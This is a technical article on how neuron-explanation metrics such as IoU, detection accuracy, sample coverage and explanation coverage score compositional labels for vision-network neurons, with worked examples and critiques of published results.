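A search that maximised activation coverage alone would accept every OR and would tend to produce the largest concepts in the dataset, with similar formulas for very different neurons. Maximising detection accuracy alone would favour concepts with very few pixels, because one small region inside the activation mask is enough for a perfect score. La Rosa and colleagues therefore use the two scores to examine formulas that a search has already chosen by IoU.

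Human evaluation can also miss labels that are too broad. In a common check, raters see only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and decide whether a label fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall, because the raters never see places where the label is true and the neuron is inactive. Such raters would have no reason to reject "animal" for the pet neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues class the human ratings that Bau and colleagues collected as a close variant of this check.

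La Rosa and Gilpin found overly general labels of this kind in their 2025 study of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species. They compared two ways of producing concept masks. One used a segmentation model with a fixed list of everyday categories, which led to labels such as "bird" and "animal". The other used a model that accepts any words, with a list that included species, colours and parts of birds. For the strongest of five activation ranges, the average scores were:

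| Source of the concept masks | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of categories | 0.674 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| Words chosen for the task | 0.188 | 0.131 | 0.077 |

The general labels score more than three times as high on activation coverage. But the neurons are active on only about 3% of the pixels these labels cover, so the labels are nearly useless for predicting which birds a neuron will fire on, or where on a bird it will fire.

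In the same study, 100 people rated explanations from 1 to 5. For the bird classifier, labels from the fixed list had a higher average rating for alignment, meaning that the concepts appear in at least some of the active regions (3.83 against 3.32), but a much lower one for relevance to telling species apart (2.59 against 4.30). La Rosa and Gilpin remark that it is difficult for non-experts to give "bird" a low rating, since the photographs do show birds.

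## What did the first test of detection accuracy find?

The first study of detection accuracy appeared in 2021 and used the term for a ratio of images, not pixels. Makinwa and colleagues wanted to grade explanations with a score that the search had not already maximised. They object that IoU always ranks a longer formula above a more precise one, although research on how people explain things favours selective and precise explanations. "Precise" here means short and specific, and does not refer to the precision measured alongside recall.

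### A score that counts images

Their score measures how consistently a neuron detects its label. It is the share of the images containing the label in which the neuron's activation touches it:

DetAcc(L), by image = images where M and S overlap / images that contain L

An image counts if the activation and the concept share at least one pixel. In the worked example, the activation overlaps a river in 36 of the 40 images that contain one, so "river" scores 0.90. "River OR fountain" scores 52 / 80 = 0.65, and "river OR lake OR sea" scores 84 / 120 = 0.70.

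In 2023, La Rosa and colleagues reused the name "detection accuracy" for the pixel ratio and listed the image ratio separately as sample coverage. The 2021 and 2023 papers share two authors, and the switch most likely came from the notation. The 2021 formula divides one sum of masks by another, just as a pixel ratio would, and only the accompanying text explains that the sums count images. In their 2025 paper on open-vocabulary explanations, La Rosa and Gilpin again list detection accuracy among the metrics that count pixels.

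The two versions can give very different scores. "River" scores 0.90 by image but 0.40 by pixel, so readers need to know which version each paper uses before comparing values across papers. All the results from the 2021 study use the image-level score.

### Single concepts against longer formulas

Makinwa and colleagues tested the score on the final layers of ResNet-18, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. All four had learned to recognise scenes from Places365, a large collection of photographs sorted by type of place. They used ADE20K as the probing dataset and kept only the concepts with at least five examples, which left 1,093 of the 1,105: 518 objects, 468 scenes, 96 parts and 11 colours.

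Each neuron received two labels, both chosen by IoU in the usual way: the single concept from Network Dissection and a beam-search formula of up to three concepts. The table gives the share of neurons for which each label scored higher:

| Network | Neurons | Formula has higher IoU | Formula has higher detection accuracy | Single concept has higher detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 99.8% | 43.16% | 56.45% |
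| AlexNet | 256 | 100% | 60.94% | 37.89% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 99.95% | 45.31% | 53.76% |
| DenseNet-161 | 2,208 | 99.95% | 42.82% | 56.46% |

Allowing more concepts cannot lower a neuron's best IoU, so the only surprising IoU results are the exceptions. There is one such neuron in each of three networks, and the cause may be an implementation detail.

Detection accuracy divides the neurons much more evenly. In ResNet-18, the formula scores higher for 221 neurons and the single concept for 289, with two ties. AlexNet is the only network in which the formulas win more often, and the reason is unclear. A poor fit between neurons and concepts can't fully explain this. When La Rosa and Gilpin compared search methods, the formulas for both AlexNet and DenseNet-161 had a lower IoU than ResNet-18's, but the single concepts win more often in DenseNet-161.

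Makinwa and colleagues also generated formulas of up to ten concepts for ResNet-18. As the formulas got longer, average IoU generally rose and average detection accuracy generally fell. Mu and Andreas had already found the rise in IoU in the same network, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Makinwa and colleagues infer that IoU rewards verbose explanations and detection accuracy penalises them. In their view, if a longer formula still has a higher detection accuracy, the reason is its content, because length alone brings no advantage. However, a penalty on length is also a bias, and for formulas with OR it follows largely from how detection accuracy works.

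### Why OR tends to lower the score

When OR adds a concept, the pixel version of detection accuracy becomes a weighted mean of the old score and the score on the added pixels. The image-level score behaves the same way if the concepts occur in different images. The score of "L OR C" is then the mean of the two separate scores, weighted by the number of images that contain each part. When OR joins any number of concepts that occur in different images, the formula's score cannot be higher than that of its highest-scoring part, and the two are equal only if all the parts have the same score.

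In the worked example, "OR fountain" adds 40 images to the 40 that contain rivers. If no image contains both, the activation touches a fountain in 16 of the new images, so "fountain" scores 0.40. "River" scores 0.90, so "river OR fountain" scores 0.65, halfway between the two, even though adding "fountain" raised the IoU.

A longer formula can score lower without being a worse description. Neuron 106, which Makinwa and colleagues use to illustrate how IoU rises with formula length, responds to sports grounds. If it fired on 95% of bullrings, 85% of pitches and 75% of tennis courts (invented figures), "bullring" alone would score 0.95. Adding the other two would lower the score, because they bring in different photographs, on which the neuron fires less often. But a reader would learn only from the longer formula that the neuron responds to sports grounds in general.

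Detection accuracy does not reflect this gain because, like the pixel version, it does not penalize activity outside the label. In the worked example, the neuron fires in 100 images. Of these, 64 fall outside "river" and only 16 fall outside "river OR lake OR sea", yet "river" has the higher detection accuracy.

An OR formula can still score higher than the single concept from Network Dissection. Network Dissection picks the concept with the highest IoU, but the neuron may detect another concept more reliably. If the search adds that other concept, the score rises but stays below the added concept's own score.

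When concepts appear in the same images, joining them with OR can even score higher than the best single concept. Suppose ten photographs each show a table and a chair, and the activation touches only the table in six of them and only the chair in the other four. The separate scores are 0.6 and 0.4, but "table OR chair" scores 1. Detection accuracy therefore favors formulas that list the furniture of one room over those that list different kinds of place.

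Adding AND or AND NOT to a formula can also raise the score, as it can when scoring by pixel. The longer formula excludes an image only if no part of the image fits it, so "water AND NOT blue" excludes only images of water in which all the water is blue.

Most formulas from such searches use OR, so averaging probably causes much of the decline with length. The decline also suggests that the neurons detect the added concepts less consistently than the earlier ones. But a search that adds the best-fitting concepts first would tend to produce this pattern for any neuron that responds to several things, some more reliably than others.

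### Comparing the scores with the network's accuracy

Makinwa and colleagues compared both scores with the network's success at classifying images to find out which score is the better guide. They took the idea from Mu and Andreas, who measured a network's accuracy on the inputs that activate a given neuron. In ResNet-18, Mu and Andreas found a correlation of 0.31 between this accuracy and the neuron's IoU, using formulas of up to ten concepts.

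Makinwa and colleagues chose the images using both the neuron and its label. For each neuron, they collected the images in which it fires and the images that match its label. In the worked example, the neuron fires in 100 images and 40 images contain a river. If it fires in 36 of those 40, the union (images in either collection) has 104 images and the intersection (images in both) has 36.

They computed the network's accuracy on each set and then correlated it with the two scores across the neurons in ResNet-18's final layer:

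| Labels | IoU, union | Detection accuracy, union | IoU, intersection | Detection accuracy, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single concepts | 0.2224 | 0.3615 | 0.0365 | 0.5799 |
| Formulas of up to three concepts | 0.2733 | 0.3294 | 0.1158 | 0.4876 |

Detection accuracy has the higher correlation in every comparison, but its lead is only 0.06 for the three-concept formulas on the union. With 512 neurons, each of these correlations has a margin of error of about ±0.08, so that lead could be due to chance.

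Detection accuracy's lead over IoU on the intersection is far too large for that. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. For the three-concept formulas, detection accuracy accounts for 24% of the variation in the network's accuracy on the intersection, and IoU accounts for about 1%.

As formulas grow from one concept to ten, the correlations for detection accuracy generally fall, while those for IoU generally rise. Makinwa and colleagues conclude that short labels already capture the concepts that matter for the network's predictions, and that the extra concepts matter less. The same reasoning applied to the IoU results would support the opposite conclusion. Mu and Andreas also found that the correlation for IoU rises with formula length, which they connect to longer formulas explaining the neurons better.

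The fall for detection accuracy may also come from averaging. A formula of ten concepts pools many kinds of image, so scores probably vary less between neurons, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

### Using detection accuracy in the search

Makinwa and colleagues next tried using detection accuracy to find explanations as well as grade them. In their first attempt, the beam still held the formulas with the highest IoU, but at each step the search chose the one with the highest detection accuracy. They set no maximum formula length and ran the search until detection accuracy stopped improving. It gave 438 of the 512 neurons (85.5%) a single-concept label.

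This is unsurprising because the score is a weighted mean. Once the search has chosen the concept in the beam that the neuron detects most reliably, adding a less reliably detected concept from other images can only lower the score. Rare concepts also have an advantage, as they do with the pixel version, but the beam limits this problem because it admits only labels with a relatively high IoU.

For both scores, the new labels also correlated more weakly with the network's accuracy than the ordinary three-concept formulas did. Makinwa and colleagues concluded that detection accuracy is not suitable for choosing explanations in this way.

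In their second attempt, they used it only to decide when to stop:

1. Find the single concept with the highest IoU.
2. Extend the search by one concept, again choosing the formula by IoU.
3. If detection accuracy has risen, keep the longer formula and repeat step 2. Otherwise, return the shorter one.

In the worked example, this search would move from "river" to "river OR fountain", but return "river" because detection accuracy drops from 0.90 to 0.65. With this rule, researchers don't have to choose a maximum length in advance. The explanations varied more in length than in the first attempt, and those for 245 neurons (48%) were single concepts.

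The correlations between detection accuracy and the network's accuracy were as follows:

| Source of the labels | Union | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection (single concepts) | 0.3615 | 0.5799 |
| Beam search, up to three concepts | 0.3294 | 0.4876 |
| Detection accuracy selects the formula | 0.2247 | 0.3603 |
| Detection accuracy only stops the search | 0.3409 | 0.5331 |

The stopping rule improves on the ordinary three-concept formulas, as Makinwa and colleagues emphasise, but the single concepts from Network Dissection have higher correlations and need no stopping rule. Nearly half of the stopping rule's labels are single concepts, so we would expect its results to lie between the first two rows. The correlations provide no evidence that fitting the length to each neuron has a benefit of its own.

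The stopping rule lowered the correlations for IoU to 0.2007 on the union and −0.0546 on the intersection. Makinwa and colleagues take this as further evidence that IoU favours longer explanations.

They also argue that the rule reveals specialised neurons that the longer formulas had hidden. They inspected the 245 single-concept labels by hand and judged that 179 of them summed up what the longer formula listed, as "bathroom" would sum up a list of toilets, showers and sinks. For the other 66, the longer formulas had failed to raise the score. A single-concept label is therefore not enough to show that a neuron is specialised, since by their count that conclusion would be wrong for 27% of these neurons.

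The rule also evaluates only one added concept at a time, so the search stops if the second concept lowers detection accuracy slightly, even if a third would have raised it well above the starting point. Makinwa and colleagues suggest allowing small drops, perhaps with a tolerance that shrinks as the formula grows, but they did not test this.

Later work returned to a fixed maximum length. In their paper on optimal formulas, La Rosa and Gilpin describe the maximum as a value the user sets, typically between 3 and 10.

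### Is detection accuracy more objective?

Makinwa and colleagues conclude that detection accuracy evaluates explanations more objectively than IoU. They are right that it is a more independent check, because it could have favoured either label. But a score that is independent of the search can still be biased, as the effect of OR shows.

The correlations with the network's accuracy add less support than they seem to. They compare different neurons, each with one label, but the score is meant to compare different labels for the same neuron. Neurons with a high detection accuracy may simply respond to images that the network classifies well. That would not tell us whether "river" or "river OR fountain" better describes a particular neuron. The study's first search experiment comes closest to testing this. It replaced many labels with ones that had a higher detection accuracy, and the correlations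 fell.

Another difficulty is that the label helps determine which images enter the comparison. Some concepts look much the same in every photograph. A neuron may fire in most images of such a concept, and the network may classify most of them correctly. Detection accuracy and the network's accuracy would then both be high, even if the label left out most of what the neuron responds to.

Scene labels make this especially likely. The detection accuracy of a scene label is the share of that scene's images in which the neuron fires anywhere. The networks in the study classify scenes, and they may have neurons that fire consistently for the scenes they recognise best. In ResNet-18, most single-concept labels are scenes, and single concepts have the highest correlations in the study. Repeating the comparison without scene labels would show how much of the correlation depends on them.

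A more basic problem is that a neuron can have a good explanation and still make the network less accurate. Mu and Andreas found a correlation of −0.60 between IoU and accuracy in their language network for pairs of sentences, so the network tended to be less accurate when the neurons with the best-fitting formulas were active. One of these neurons responds to words such as "eating", "sitting" and "sleeping" in the second sentence and pushes the network towards answering that the two sentences contradict each other. A formula that correctly describes this shortcut is a good explanation of the neuron, even if the shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

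If correlation with accuracy were a valid test of a score, IoU would pass for images and fail for sentences. Mu and Andreas attribute the difference to the concepts rather than to IoU. The image annotations describe things that matter for recognising places, but individual words are too simple for a task that requires reasoning, so a neuron that closely matches one is probably relying on a shortcut.

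A weak correlation is also hard to interpret. One reviewer of Mu and Andreas's paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) asked whether individual neurons contribute little to accuracy or whether the method fails to find good explanations. The same question applies to IoU's correlation of 0.1158 on the intersection. The formulas may be poor, or scene classification may not depend on how closely a neuron's activation follows an object's outline.

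Removing some neurons and measuring how much accuracy the network loses would show more directly which ones it relies on. Makinwa and colleagues suggest that detection accuracy could help decide which neurons to remove, but leave that experiment to future work.

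## What changes when images are counted instead of pixels?

Pixel scores give an image with a wide river more weight than one with a narrow river. Counting images gives both the same weight.

La Rosa and colleagues define a pair of scores that count images. One is sample coverage, which they list as a new score, although it is the same ratio as the image-level detection accuracy discussed above. The other is explanation coverage:

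SampleCov(L) = images where M and S overlap / images that contain L

ExplCov(L) = images where M and S overlap / images where the neuron fires in the activation range

Both scores have the same numerator, the number of images in which at least one active pixel lies inside the label mask. If the river is in one corner and the activation in the opposite corner, the image counts as a failure for both scores, even though the label is present and the neuron fires.

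Sample coverage is the image-level counterpart of detection accuracy, because it measures how much of what the label covers also activates the neuron. Explanation coverage is the counterpart of activation coverage. It measures how much of the neuron's activity the label accounts for, and so how complete the label is within one activation range. As with activation coverage, adding a concept to the label with OR can never lower explanation coverage, and adding one with AND or AND NOT can never raise it.

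### Descriptions that give the wrong denominator

Written descriptions of explanation coverage don't always match its formula. La Rosa and colleagues comment that a value close to one means the neuron fires when the input includes the label, but that describes a high sample coverage. The 2023 formula for explanation coverage divides by the number of images where the neuron fires, so a high value means that when the neuron fires in the range, its activation usually touches the label.

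La Rosa's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, repeats the correct formula but describes the denominator as the images annotated with the label. That description can't be right, because it would make explanation coverage identical to sample coverage, and the thesis reports averages of 0.14 for explanation coverage and 0.53 for sample coverage for three-concept formulas in ResNet-18. La Rosa and Gilpin's November 2025 paper on open-vocabulary explanations describes the denominator correctly, and its formula agrees with the one from 2023.

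In the worked example, "river" has an explanation coverage of 36 / 100 = 0.36, because the neuron fires in 100 images and its activation touches a river in 36 of them. Using 40 as the denominator would incorrectly give 0.90.

### All five scores for the worked example

| Label | IoU | Detection accuracy | Sample coverage | Activation coverage | Explanation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: river | 0.216 | 0.40 | 36 / 40 = 0.90 | 0.32 | 36 / 100 = 0.36 |
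| B: river OR fountain | 0.235 | 0.38 | 52 / 80 = 0.65 | 0.38 | 52 / 100 = 0.52 |
| C: river OR lake OR sea | 0.129 | 0.13 | 84 / 120 = 0.70 | 0.80 | 84 / 100 = 0.84 |

IoU prefers label B, but sample coverage prefers label A and puts B last. Explanation coverage prefers label C, as activation coverage does.

Pixel and image counts can also rank two labels differently. Label B has almost three times the detection accuracy of label C but lower sample coverage. Lakes and seas are large, so label C covers 2,500 pixels in an average image that contains it, compared with 625 for label B. The neuron's activation overlaps label C in a slightly larger share of the images that contain it, but covers a much smaller share of the label's pixels.

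This difference can change which label scores highest overall. Combining the two image scores the way IoU combines detection accuracy and activation coverage gives 0.35 for label A, 0.41 for B and 0.62 for C. Label C has the highest combined score by image, although it has the lowest IoU by pixel.

### Why the two coverages belong together

A label can have high sample coverage even if it explains almost none of a neuron's activity. In one test in La Rosa's thesis, the search maximises pixel-level detection accuracy instead of IoU. For the strongest of five activation ranges, average sample coverage rose from 0.53 to 0.64, but explanation coverage fell from 0.21 to 0.03. Sample coverage alone would be misleading here, because the activation did not overlap the new labels in 97% of the images where the neuron fired in that range.

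Explanation coverage has the opposite weakness of favouring labels that appear in many images. La Rosa reports that maximising activation coverage produces combinations of colours. A scene fills its images completely, but colours appear in far more images. Maximising explanation coverage would probably produce similar labels, since an image counts if a single pixel of the right colour falls inside the activation.

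La Rosa and Gilpin's comparison of three sources of concept masks shows how closely the image scores can follow the pixel scores. These are the averages for the strongest of five activation ranges in ResNet-18:

| Source of the concept masks | Detection accuracy | Sample coverage | Activation coverage | Explanation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.137 | 0.246 | 0.183 | 0.285 |
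| Segmentation model, fixed list of categories | 0.109 | 0.174 | 0.213 | 0.343 |
| Segmentation model, any words | 0.139 | 0.212 | 0.214 | 0.311 |

The fixed list has the lowest detection accuracy and sample coverage. Human annotations have the lowest activation coverage and explanation coverage but the highest sample coverage, and their detection accuracy is almost equal to that of the any-words model.

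The fixed list's lower sample coverage and higher explanation coverage are unlikely to be due to chance if the coverage scores come from the same 512 neurons as the study's main experiment, because each average would then have a margin of error of about ±0.02 or less. La Rosa and Gilpin consider the coverage results comparable across the three sources because the standard deviations are large, up to 0.21. But a standard deviation describes how much individual neurons differ, and an average over many neurons is far more precise.

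### What counting images gains

Sample coverage does not penalise a neuron for firing on only a small part of a large object. For example, if a neuron detects buses by their wheels, its detection accuracy for "bus" would be low, because wheels are a small part of a bus, but its sample coverage could be close to 1.

The difference is greatest for scenes. In the earlier example of a scene that fills exactly the 50 images where the neuron fires, IoU cannot exceed 0.10, but sample coverage and explanation coverage are both 1.

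Image counts also depend less on exact outlines. Every misplaced pixel along the blurred border of an activation affects the pixel scores, but it affects the image scores only if it changes whether the activation and the concept overlap at all in that image.

For the top 0.5% of activations in ResNet-18, La Rosa and colleagues measured these averages:

| Labels | Detection accuracy | Sample coverage | Activation coverage | Explanation coverage |
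|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single concepts | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Formulas of up to three concepts | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Sample coverage is three to four times as high as detection accuracy. On average, the neuron's activation overlaps the label in more than half of the images that contain it, but covers less than a fifth of the label's area. Single concepts score higher than formulas on sample coverage and lower on detection accuracy. La Rosa and colleagues connect this to the many scenes among the single concepts. But in AlexNet and DenseNet-161, where they tested 50 neurons each, single concepts had the higher average on both scores.

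Explanation coverage is much lower. In 86% of the images where an average neuron is strongly active, its activation does not overlap the label at all. Allowing three concepts instead of one does not improve this figure in ResNet-18, but it raises explanation coverage in DenseNet-161 from 0.05 to 0.09.

La Rosa and colleagues also tested 50 neurons of the same ResNet-18 with the Pascal dataset, whose annotations include objects, parts and colours but no scenes. The average sample coverage of single concepts was only 0.25, and their explanation coverage was 0.32. The lack of scene labels may explain part of the drop in sample coverage, but the photographs are different too. Detection accuracy also fell, from 0.15 to 0.08.

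### One shared pixel is enough

Because of this tolerance, an overlap of one pixel counts as much as a perfect match. In the worked example, the activation covers an average of 444 river pixels in each of the 36 images where it overlaps a river. If it covered only one river pixel in each, the sample coverage of "river" would still be 0.90, but its detection accuracy would fall from 0.40 to 0.0009.

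Counting images favors large labels most, because a randomly placed activation is likely to overlap them. In the worked example, an average of 500 pixels are active in each image where the neuron fires. Suppose they form a square of 22 by 22 pixels, placed at random in an image of 100 by 100. The square has 79 possible starting positions in each direction.

Now put a square lake of 50 by 50 pixels in the middle of the image. The patch reaches the lake's columns from 22 + 50 − 1 = 71 of the 79 horizontal positions, and its rows from 71 of the 79 vertical positions. The probability that the patch touches the lake is therefore

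(71 / 79)² = 0.81

The lake fills only a quarter of the image, but a random patch touches it four times out of five. The same calculation for other sizes gives the third column of this table:

| Label in the middle of the image | Share of the image | Chance that the patch touches it | Chance that at least half of the patch lies inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fountain, 16 by 16 pixels | 2.6% | 22% | 0.8% |
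| River, 32 by 32 pixels | 10% | 45% | 14% |
| Lake, 50 by 50 pixels | 25% | 81% | 38% |
| Scene, whole image | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These chances apply only to images where the label is present and the neuron fires. They matter most when a neuron responds to something else that often appears in the same photographs.

Label C covers as many pixels in an average image as this lake. Suppose all 100 images where the neuron fires contain a river, lake or sea, but the position of the activation is unrelated to the water. If the water always had the lake's shape and position, the activation would touch it in about 81 images by chance. Explanation coverage would be 0.81 and sample coverage 81 / 120 = 0.68, close to the actual scores of 0.84 and 0.70.

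The difference would appear in the pixel scores. A randomly placed patch has, on average, 40% of its pixels inside the lake, so activation coverage would be 0.40, compared with the actual value of 0.80 for label C.

### Requiring more overlap or subtracting chance

The 2023 definitions set no minimum overlap. One possible rule would count an image only if at least half of the activation lies inside the label. This would reduce the chance of a random success from 81% to 38% for the lake and from 45% to 14% for the river (last column of the table).

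The rule would not help with scenes, which contain every active pixel in their images. It would also be strict for small objects. The fountain has 256 pixels and the patch has 484, so the patch would have to cover almost the whole fountain to pass. A neuron that reliably detects fountains could still fail because its enlarged activation map is too coarse.

Requiring half of the label to be active would avoid this problem, but a patch of 484 pixels cannot cover half of the river or the lake. The score would again penalise a neuron for firing on a small part of a large object. Any minimum also requires choosing a cut-off.

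Subtracting a chance baseline avoids the cut-off. Harth's ImRoU subtracts a multiple of the expected random overlap from a pixel score, and image scores could be corrected in a similar way. We could move each activation to a random position in its own image, recompute the coverage, and compare it with the original score. Under the assumptions above, label C's explanation coverage of 0.84 would be only 0.03 above its baseline.

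Another option is to shuffle the activation masks between images. Label C appears in 12% of all images, and a random patch touches it in 81% of those, so the baseline would be about 0.10. A score of 0.84 is very good compared with this baseline.

The choice of baseline depends on what the label is supposed to predict. Moving the activation within its image tests whether the label predicts where the neuron fires. Exchanging masks between images also tests whether the label predicts which images activate the neuron. A scene label covers the whole image, so it can never beat the baseline that moves the activation, and only exchanging masks can show whether a neuron responds to that kind of scene.

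A simpler aid is to report the label's size next to its coverage. La Rosa and colleagues include the label mask's average size as an optional statistic, but they average over the whole dataset. Label C would have an average size of 3%, although it fills 25% of an average image that contains it. Readers need the 25% figure to judge how often a random activation would touch the label.

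## Do the scores cover the neuron's weaker activations?

All the scores described so far compare a label with the activation mask of one activation range. That range is usually the top 0.5% of activations, so the scores don't measure how strongly the neuron activates on the other 99.5% of pixels. In the worked example, a label that matched the activation mask exactly would score 1 on every measure but account for only 50,000 of the ten million pixels. The scores would be the same even if the neuron were weakly active on three million others.

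Explaining a neuron's full range of activations therefore requires more than one formula. In 2023, La Rosa and colleagues introduced Clustered Compositional Explanations, a method for finding these formulas.

### One formula for each range

The method has four steps:

1. Collect all of the neuron's non-zero activations over the probing dataset.
2. Divide them into five groups with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means starts with five values as centres, assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
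3. Use the smallest and largest activation in each group as the limits of an activation range.
4. For each range, mark the pixels whose activation lies between the limits, and search for the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU.

Each neuron gets five formulas, one for each activation range. The highest range includes the traditional top 0.5% and some weaker activations. Pixels where the activation is exactly zero fall outside every range, so no formula describes them.

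La Rosa and colleagues chose clustering over fixed percentiles because a percentile boundary could separate activations that belong together. If half of a neuron's response to cars fell on each side of the boundary, "car" might fit neither range well. They used five clusters because with more, the labels were mostly repeats and fewer than about 30% were new.

La Rosa attributes the earlier focus on the highest activations to computing time. An ordinary beam search is slow even for one range, and wider ranges take longer because the activation mask has fewer empty rows to skip. The 2023 method first estimates an upper limit on each formula's IoU. For an OR formula, for example, the overlap with the activation mask can't exceed the sum of its two parts' overlaps. The search then computes the exact IoU only for formulas whose upper limit is high enough to enter the beam. In a test on 100 neurons,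 this reduced the average number of exact calculations from 39,656 to 129. The search still finds the best formula within the beam, because the estimate is never below the true IoU.

### The scores fall as activations get stronger

These are the averages for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, with the traditional top 0.5% for comparison:

| Activation range | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | Explanation coverage | Sample coverage |
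|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Average of the five | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Top 0.5% only | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.53 |

If we take the scores at face value, the weakest activations have the best explanations. Their formulas have three times the IoU of the formulas for the strongest activations, and their explanation coverage is almost perfect.

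The labels contradict this reading. La Rosa and colleagues found that the formulas for the two lowest ranges were often unions of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", or mixtures of colours and general concepts, such as "Black OR Blue OR Sky". The same few labels also recurred across many neurons. To test whether the neurons had learned colours, La Rosa and colleagues applied the method to untrained networks, whose weights are random. All five ranges in those networks received labels of this kind.

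Default labels are the labels that the search returns when the activations follow no concept, and an activation range with such a label is called unspecialised. In a sample of 128 neurons from ResNet-18, 93% of the lowest ranges were unspecialised. The count was also repeated in DenseNet-161, where the layer examined can produce negative activations. ResNet-18's layer can't, because it ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

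| Activation range | ResNet-18: default labels | ResNet-18: IoU | DenseNet-161: default labels | DenseNet-161: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 0.27 | 5% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.15 | 60% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.12 | 95% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0% | 0.10 | 30% | 0.20 |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.11 |

In DenseNet-161, the activations close to zero fall in the middle range, and the default labels and high scores shift to that range too. IoU is therefore highest for activations near zero, whichever range they fall in.

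### Why default labels score so well

Chance overlap is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose a range covers a share m of all pixels, a label covers a share s, and the two are unrelated. The overlap is then ms, and the expected scores are:

Activation coverage = s

Detection accuracy = m

IoU = ms / (m + s − ms)

For a fixed m, this IoU rises as s grows, so a search that maximises IoU will choose the largest label it can build. Adding colours makes a label much larger because each colour appears in so many photographs. If a range covers 34% of the pixels and each of three colours covers a different 18%, the expected IoU is 0.13 for one colour, 0.21 for two and 0.26 for all three. For all three, the expected activation coverage is 0.54 and the expected detection accuracy is 0.34. The sizes in this example are invented and the label gives no information about the neuron, yet the scores are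 very close to those in the lowest range of ResNet-18.

The image scores are high for a similar reason. If both masks are spread over most photographs, they will share at least one pixel in nearly all of them.

In the top 0.5% of activations, the IoU expected by chance is at most 0.005. The average detection accuracy in that range is 0.18, which is 36 times the level expected by chance. The IoU of 0.08 in that range is much stronger evidence of a match than the IoU of 0.27 in the lowest range.

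### Human and model-made masks

The November 2025 comparison of concept masks by La Rosa and Gilpin covers all five ranges in ResNet-18. It uses ADE20K's list of 150 concepts, which contains no colours. "Model" in this table means the segmentation model that accepts any words:

| Activation range | IoU, human | IoU, model | Activation coverage, human | Activation coverage, model | Detection accuracy, human | Detection accuracy, model | Concepts shared |
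|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 0.352 | 0.327 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.322 | 0.302 | 0.184 | 0.188 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 0.276 | 0.266 | 0.148 | 0.155 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.226 | 0.235 | 0.139 | 0.148 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 0.183 | 0.214 | 0.137 | 0.139 | 56% |

The model's values for range 3 come from the paper's appendix. The table in the main text repeats the range 2 values (0.130, 0.302 and 0.188) for range 3, which is almost certainly a copying error. The appendix agrees with the main text for every other range. The error makes the model's IoU look 27% higher than the human one in range 3, when the real difference is 3%.

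Human masks do slightly better in the two lowest ranges, and model-made masks do slightly better in the other three. La Rosa and Gilpin disregard the difference in the lowest range because the labels there are uninformative with both sources and differ by only one concept ("building" with human masks and "person" with the model's). These labels also show that the default label depends on the list of concepts, since the search uses other common concepts instead when the list has no colours.

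The last column fits this explanation. The two sources agree on 86% of the concepts in the lowest range, but on only 56% in the highest. If two methods agree on a label for the weakest activations, it may only be because the same concepts cover the most pixels in both sets of masks.

The study's other results allow a more direct check. La Rosa and Gilpin probed 50 neurons of the same network with each of six further sets of human annotations. The rows below are in order of activation coverage:

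| Probing dataset | Lowest range: activation coverage | Lowest range: detection accuracy | Lowest range: IoU | Highest range: detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 0.090 | 0.362 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.205 | 0.374 | 0.152 | 0.127 |
| Pascal-Context | 0.247 | 0.386 | 0.177 | 0.103 |
| ADE20K, 847 concepts | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.218 | 0.242 |
| ADE20K, 150 concepts | 0.352 | 0.369 | 0.219 | 0.137 |
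| Cityscapes | 0.650 | 0.353 | 0.294 | 0.068 |
| Mapillary Vistas | 0.652 | 0.363 | 0.304 | 0.080 |

In the lowest range, activation coverage varies by a factor of seven, but detection accuracy hardly changes. Chance alone would produce this pattern. If the range covers about 37% of the pixels in every dataset, any unrelated label will have a detection accuracy of about 0.37, and its activation coverage will depend only on its size. In the highest range, detection accuracy varies from 0.068 to 0.242, so the choice of concepts makes a difference there.

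The IoU of the lowest range therefore depends mostly on the photographs and their annotations. For the same network, it is four times as high with Mapillary Vistas as with Pascal VOC, probably because roads, buildings and sky fill most of a street scene, while Pascal VOC annotates a short list of objects.

Detection accuracy is almost as stable in the second range, varying between 0.184 and 0.206 across the seven datasets. Many labels in this range may also be close to chance, even though La Rosa and colleagues classed only 37% of the second ranges in their ResNet-18 sample as unspecialised.

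### Averages over the five ranges

La Rosa and colleagues point out that the two lowest ranges raise their averages. Leaving those ranges out shows how much:

| ResNet-18 | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | Explanation coverage | Sample coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five ranges | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Three highest ranges | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
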